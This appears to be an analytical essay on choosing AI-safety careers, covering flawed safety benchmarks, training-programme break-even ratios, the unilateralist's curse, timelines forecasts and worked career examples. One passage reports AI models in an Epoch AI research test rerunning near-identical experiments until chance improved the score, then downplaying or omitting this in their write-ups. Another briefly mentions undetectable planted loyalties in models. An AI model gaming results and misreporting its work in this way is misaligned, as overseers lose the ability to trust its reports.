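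Later studies support the complaint about benchmarks but show a more complicated pattern. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to ability tests than to other benchmarks with the same label, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One version of BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for new models, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

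*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that three safety benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt, so a model can look safe because it can't do the task. On R-Judge, a program that called everything unsafe would have beaten five of 21 models on the main score.

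*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early signs from several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack. The finding that scores on half of safety benchmarks rise with capability may therefore not hold for agents.

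Many benchmark scores would be a poor measure of the size of a risk even if the benchmarks tested for the right thing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% score safety as pass or fail and ignore severity. On such a test, a model that insults one user in 100 gets the same score as one that helps one user in 100 build a weapon.

These studies show that benchmark scores can mislead, but they don't show that a misleading score has ever led a company to release a dangerous model. Unless it leads to such a release, a poor benchmark wastes effort but does no harm. Its designers can reduce the risk of both waste and harm by checking how closely its scores track capability before they publish it. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so a researcher can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results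 fairly cheaply.

### The break-even ratio for training programmes

A training programme can do harm if its graduates go on to capabilities work. Ryan Kidd of MATS says the programme's records show eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job. Assuming everyone in each group has the same effect, MATS does net harm only if a capabilities worker does more than eight times as much harm as a safety worker does good.

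Kidd thinks the true figure is nowhere near that. He estimates that a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, although he doesn't think one for every ten is an unreasonable estimate. He reasons that safety is a much smaller field. If 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, adding 500 to each enlarges the first by 50% and the second by 5%.

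Kidd has a stake in the answer, and a better ratio of safety to capabilities work doesn't guarantee less risk if dangerous systems arrive sooner. The eight-to-one figure is less favourable than the one from MATS's 2024 survey, in which 49% of the 72 respondents had safety jobs and 1.4%, or one person, had a capabilities job, a ratio of 35 to 1. People who had gone into capabilities may have been less willing to answer the survey, or more people may have moved into capabilities later.

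The ratio that matters is that of safety careers to capabilities careers that the programme caused. Suppose 80 of 90 alumni work on safety and 10 on capabilities, but 72 of the 80 would have worked on safety anyway, and five of the 10 would not have gone into capabilities without the programme. The programme then added eight safety workers and five capabilities workers, and would do net harm if a capabilities worker did more than 1.6 times as much harm as a safety worker did good.

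A more basic problem, raised in a reply to the defence of MATS, is that some safety work is itself harmful. Methods that keep today's models under control may help companies build more powerful ones on which those methods fail. Suppose two of every eight safety workers do such work, and each cancels out the good done by two of the other six. The eight together then do only as much good as two useful workers (6 − 4), and a single capabilities worker who did more harm than that would outweigh them. Counting the people in each kind of work can't settle the matter, because the answer depends on what they do in their jobs.

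80,000 Hours acknowledges that field-building can backfire in other ways. Recruits may do their jobs badly or alienate potential allies, and a poor introduction to the field may put off the most capable people, who have good alternatives. The organization thinks such outcomes are much rarer than good ones. It also reports that some people think the field as a whole has done more harm than good so far, by drawing attention to AI's economic potential or making safety look like a cause of the political left. Someone who believes this can still recruit for the kinds of work they consider useful.

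MATS probably does much more good than harm if its alumni have roughly average effects. The greater danger may be one exceptional graduate, such as the founder of a frontier AI company, whose effect could exceed that of all the others combined.

### When one person can act for everyone

A group of careful people can do harm even if nearly all of them judge correctly. Suppose five research teams independently discover how to plant a secret loyalty that no current audit can find, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each team has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication beneficial. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

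1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

If 20 teams can each act alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, there is an 88% chance that at least one will go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Nobody has to be selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The curse also applies when any one participant can block a good plan. If five companies must all agree to slow down, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that slowing down would be harmful, the plan fails 41% of the time.

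Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. If the five teams accepted a majority decision, the chance of publication would fall from 41% to 0.9%. If the teams can't communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go, or assume that its own estimate is the highest and lower it.

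*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines what happens when people correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to each other. In one example, any of 15 people could publish a paper that is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. Each reasons that their choice matters only if nobody else publishes, which would suggest that the others have doubts. But if everyone stayed silent because of this reasoning, their silence would no longer reveal any doubts. If they all follow the same rule and decide independently, they do best when each person with a good impression publishes with a probability of about 14.5%. The table gives the model's results.

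| How the 15 people decide | Chance that a harmful paper comes out | Chance that a useful paper doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Each corrects for the curse alone | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Conformity can do harm when most people are wrong. If an act would do good but each of five people has only a 30% chance of seeing this, at least one will act 83% of the time, while a majority will approve it only 16% of the time. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most others with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues, who discuss his case, suggest that a vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures.

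*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm. This argument is persuasive for whistleblowing at an AI company, where colleagues may own shares and fear dismissal, so their votes wouldn't be independent judgements of the common good. It is much less persuasive for publishing a dangerous method, because the other teams have similar aims and knowledge, nobody can take the method back once it is published, and asking the other teams first takes only a few weeks.

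### Whether anyone can know the sign

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman raised a more radical doubt, arguing that nobody can know whether most actions do more good than harm in the long run. Even a trivial act can change who meets whom and therefore who is born, and the effects may continue for as long as humanity does. The consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

Suppose a research project has a foreseeable benefit of 10 units, and later effects that could add or subtract 1,000 units. If good and bad effects are equally likely, the expected impact is 10. If the bad effects have a 51% chance, the expected impact is −10, and nobody can estimate the probability precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

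One reply is that people have no reason to expect the unknown effects of an act to be worse than those of the alternative, so the two cancel out and the choice should be based on the foreseeable 10 units. Hilary Greaves, another philosopher, accepts this for effects such as who happens to be born. She thinks it fails when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Human feedback is an example because it could predictably lead to both better alignment methods and a faster race, and there is no reason to think these effects are equal.

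Another reply is that some outcomes are permanent. If humanity dies out or a small group takes power permanently, the long-run effect is easier to predict than the effect of a chance meeting. Someone who makes such an outcome less likely doesn't need to trace every later consequence, as long as the future they protect is likely to be good. This reply addresses uncertainty about the very distant future, but it doesn't settle the disputes over human feedback and Anthropic, which are about whether the work makes a catastrophe more or less likely in the next few decades.

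A sceptic who thinks the effects of our actions are unknowable can't recommend doing nothing as the safe choice, because its effects are unknowable too. By the same argument, the sceptic has no reason to prefer safety research to gardening. Few people can live by that conclusion, and it seems too strong when an action's main effects are close and visible.

Doubt about whether a project will help is a good reason to favour work that people can stop or correct if it turns out badly. A researcher who finds that a benchmark misleads developers can withdraw it and publish the reason. Starting a company is harder to undo. If the founder decides after five years that it has made the AI race worse and resigns, the company will still have its investors, staff and models.

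## Choosing work by personal fit and by how soon advanced AI may come

The kind of work that helps most on average may be the wrong choice for a particular person, because it also matters how good that person would be at it and whether they could get good at it in time.

### Personal fit and career capital

Personal fit is how well someone would do a job compared with the people who typically do it. Career capital is whatever a person takes from one job to the next that makes them more useful later, such as skills, contacts, reputation and savings.

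Suppose a typical alignment researcher does 100 units of good a year and a typical operations manager does 60. Someone who would be half as productive as the typical researcher but twice as productive as the typical manager would do 50 units in research and 120 in operations. This person would do more good in research only if the typical researcher did more than four times as much good as the typical manager.

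People often don't know their fit until they have tried the work. Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* recommends staying out of AI jobs, if necessary, to build skills and wait for a great fit rather than rushing into a mediocre one. The essay put the chance that AI able to automate science would arrive within about 15 years at more than 10%. A 10% chance over 15 years is about 0.7% a year, so waiting would have carried very little risk. The risk is greater if advanced AI is close.

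### How much training has to add

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a person's work will stop mattering, because AI has taken it over, a catastrophe has happened or the danger has passed. After three years of training, the chance that the work still matters is 0.8³, or about 51%. If it does, the person can expect to have as much useful time left as at the start. To make up for the delay, someone who produces nothing while training therefore has to be 1.95 times (1 ÷ 0.512) as productive afterwards as they would have been without the training.

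The table shows how much training has to raise output to be worthwhile. If the period has a 3% chance of closing each year, the chance that it is still open after training is 91%, so a 10% gain is enough.

| Yearly chance that the period ends | 6 months of training | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 11% | 37% |
| 20% | 12% | 25% | 95% |
| 40% | 29% | 67% | 363% |

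Short courses are worthwhile on almost any view of the future, while the case for a three-year degree depends heavily on the yearly chance.

The model leaves out retirement, which matters when the yearly chance is low. For someone with 40 working years left, the 10% in the top row becomes 14%. It also leaves out money, although a person without savings may have to take whatever job pays now. Finally, it keeps the yearly chance constant, although that chance could rise as AI improves.

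Burnout can end a person's work before the period itself ends. If the period has a 20% chance of ending each year and overwork adds a 10% yearly chance of burning out for good, the combined chance that the work stops in a given year is 28%. Expected working time then falls from 5 years to about 3.6, so the extra hours would have to raise yearly output by 40% to make up for the loss.

Work may also gain value over time. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and forecast that the multiple would reach 2.5 by March 2027. If that 25% yearly growth continued, it would cancel a 20% yearly chance of the period ending (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Three years of training in a ten-year plan would then need to raise output by only 43% to make up for the lost time (10 ÷ 7). But METR suspects that respondents overstated the effect, and its own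 staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### How far the forecasts differ

Nobody can look up the chance that advanced AI will arrive in a given year, and forecasts disagree enormously. In October 2026, *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May. Benjamin Todd told Qureshi about a third forecast, by Jack Clark of Anthropic.

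| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it |
| Anthropic staff | AI can do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | Over half expect it |
| US workers | The same | 5% expect it |
| Jack Clark | AI research is automated by the end of 2028 | 60% chance |
| AI experts | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median year 2050 |
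| Superforecasters | The same | Median year 2047 |

These are different milestones, so the forecasts conflict less than they seem. AI could make a great discovery in chemistry years before it could replace every lawyer and manager. The experts' milestone is particularly demanding. AI has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel has to agree that it has done so. The median years also assume that AI reaches this milestone before 2100, which the median expert thought was 80% likely.

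If we treat the experts' figures as a 40% chance by 2050, they imply a chance of roughly 2% a year, while Clark's forecast implies about 29% a year. Neither is a direct estimate of when a person's work will stop mattering, because the most important decisions about AI could come well before it can do every office job, and human work could remain useful for some time after AI research is automated.

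Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, but they also chose to join a company that expects rapid progress, and many own its shares. The experts, however, have tended to be cautious. In the same survey, they expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours. This is a reason to expect some milestones earlier than the experts do, though progress on software is weak evidence about most occupations.

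*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how individual forecasters also change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers known for expecting AGI soon, pushed their forecasts later during 2025 and then moved them earlier again in 2026. A career plan that makes sense only if AGI arrives on one particular date may therefore stop making sense within a year or two, as forecasts change.

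### Which human work AI will replace first

AI has advanced most in work that a computer can check, such as code that can be tested. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier companies now program entirely through AI systems. He is confident that AI will automate much more engineering, but he wrote in a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, that there is little evidence of AI producing big new scientific ideas.

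*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI models can carry out whole research projects. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training method, giving each model 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for AI. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain once Epoch AI allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and they played this down or left it out in their write-ups.

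Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data also failed to match it fully. This suggests that they still have difficulty carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them.

In a July 2026 study, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars for computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some impressive directions, dropped them based on poor data, and finished with more than half of their main budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats.

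Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. The research team is also known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive, and acknowledges this. But METR found a similar weakness in a November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

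Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the remaining human advantage may not last. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models scored 65% on tasks from Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research. METR's assessment of Anthropic estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that some well-informed people had expected much less. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

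Until AI can do a whole job, the parts it can't do limit how much it speeds up the work. If AI makes 70% of a researcher's work 100 times faster, the whole job goes only about 3.3 times as fast. Nearly all the remaining time goes to the other 30%, so skill at that part becomes more valuable. That part currently seems to include choosing what to study, noticing when a project has failed, and checking whether an AI system's claims are true.

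Hiring at Anthropic fits this pattern. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Junior posts fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. The company tripled in size over the past year, so the number of junior hires may have fallen much less than their share. Even so, a beginner can't count on routine coding skills to get hired there.

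### How career advice changed in 2026

In February 2026 Todd was shocked to hear forecasters with good track records give a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year. He told Qureshi in May that he hadn't seriously considered it could happen so soon. His advice now puts more weight on moving quickly. 80,000 Hours promotes his plan for moving into AI risk work within months, and a guide by Matt Beard, one of its advisers, to doing so in three months.

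Todd plans for three scenarios, from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and doesn't want everyone to bet on the shortest timeline. He also takes career stage into account, since a senior official may be at their most influential now, while a new graduate may have far more influence in ten years. He adds that people who aren't technical researchers can help too.

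Todd recommends starting with skills that are valuable today and adjusting as that changes. He wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because the pay gap may take a long time to close. He would instead suggest office work that is harder for AI, such as managing people or handling messy problems.

The advice to move within months suits people who already have a useful skill better than it suits beginners. By November the short scenario looked closer. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that the company's research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. If that is right, someone who starts a three-year degree now will finish about two years too late to do the research it prepares them for.

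### A student

A student about to graduate has 40 working years ahead and three options. An operations job at a small safety group would produce 30 units of good a year from the start. A nine-month fellowship would lead to work that produces 40 units a year, and a three-year doctorate would lead to research that produces 50. The table shows the expected total from each option before the period ends or the student retires.

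| Option | Total at a 20% yearly chance | Total at a 3% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Operations job now | 150 | 704 |
| Nine-month fellowship | 169 | 909 |
| Three-year doctorate | 128 | 1,028 |

The doctorate is the best option if advanced AI is a long way off, but the worst if it comes soon. A student who can't decide between the two forecasts should lean towards the doctorate, because it gains 119 units over the fellowship in the long case and loses only 41 in the short one. The fellowship is better only if the student thinks the short case is at least about 75% likely.

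That assumes a year of work is equally valuable in both cases. If a year mattered three times as much when few years were left, the fellowship would be the better choice at a probability of about one half. It would also be better if AI learned to do the research during the doctorate, since the 50 units would then never appear. The decision depends mainly on the yearly chance and on how much the doctorate would add. The fellowship would also show the student within months whether research suits them, and they could still apply for a doctorate afterwards.

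### A mid-career security engineer

An engineer with twelve years in computer security could spend three months learning how AI companies train and store their models, then work on protecting them. Or they could spend two years retraining as an alignment researcher. Suppose typical security work produces 80 units a year and typical alignment research 100, and the engineer would be 1.5 times as good as the typical security specialist but only 0.9 times as good as the typical alignment researcher.

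Security work then produces 120 units a year and alignment research 90. Security work also starts 21 months sooner, so it is the better choice whether the yearly chance is 3% or 20%. For alignment research to be the better choice, it would have to be about 1.8 times as valuable as security work at 3%, and about 2.5 times as valuable at 20%.

This engineer's choice depends on fit and replaceability, and hardly at all on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. If an equally good specialist would take the security job anyway, the engineer should look for a post that is harder to fill. Such posts probably exist, since security at frontier companies is still relatively weak, according to Todd. He doubts that anyone can yet keep out a determined national adversary, but thinks better security would reduce the number of attackers who could succeed and slow down those who still could.

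### A well-paid professional who will not change jobs

A surgeon who earns $400,000 a year wants to donate $40,000 of it and stay in medicine. The surgeon's fit for AI work and the cost of training are therefore irrelevant, but the timing model still applies to the donation.

If the surgeon invests the $40,000 at 7% a year, it grows to about $49,000 in three years. If the period has a 20% chance of ending each year, there is a 51% chance that the money can still help by then, so its expected value is about $25,000. Giving now is better unless a dollar given in three years would do about 60% more good than a dollar given now. If the yearly chance of the period ending is 3%, the expected value of waiting is about $45,000, slightly more than giving now. The two options are equal when that chance is about 6.5%.

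The best time to give also depends on other donors. If Anthropic's shareholders give large sums in the next few years, a small donation may do less good then than it would today, which favours giving now even at 3%.

Todd suggests that people who stay in their jobs can also help others move into this work, or build skills in case they want to switch later. Building skills is worth taking seriously if the surgeon is staying because a mortgage has two years left. A surgeon who stays for love of surgery would probably achieve more by helping a hospital's finance director find a post at a safety organisation than by taking a course in machine learning.
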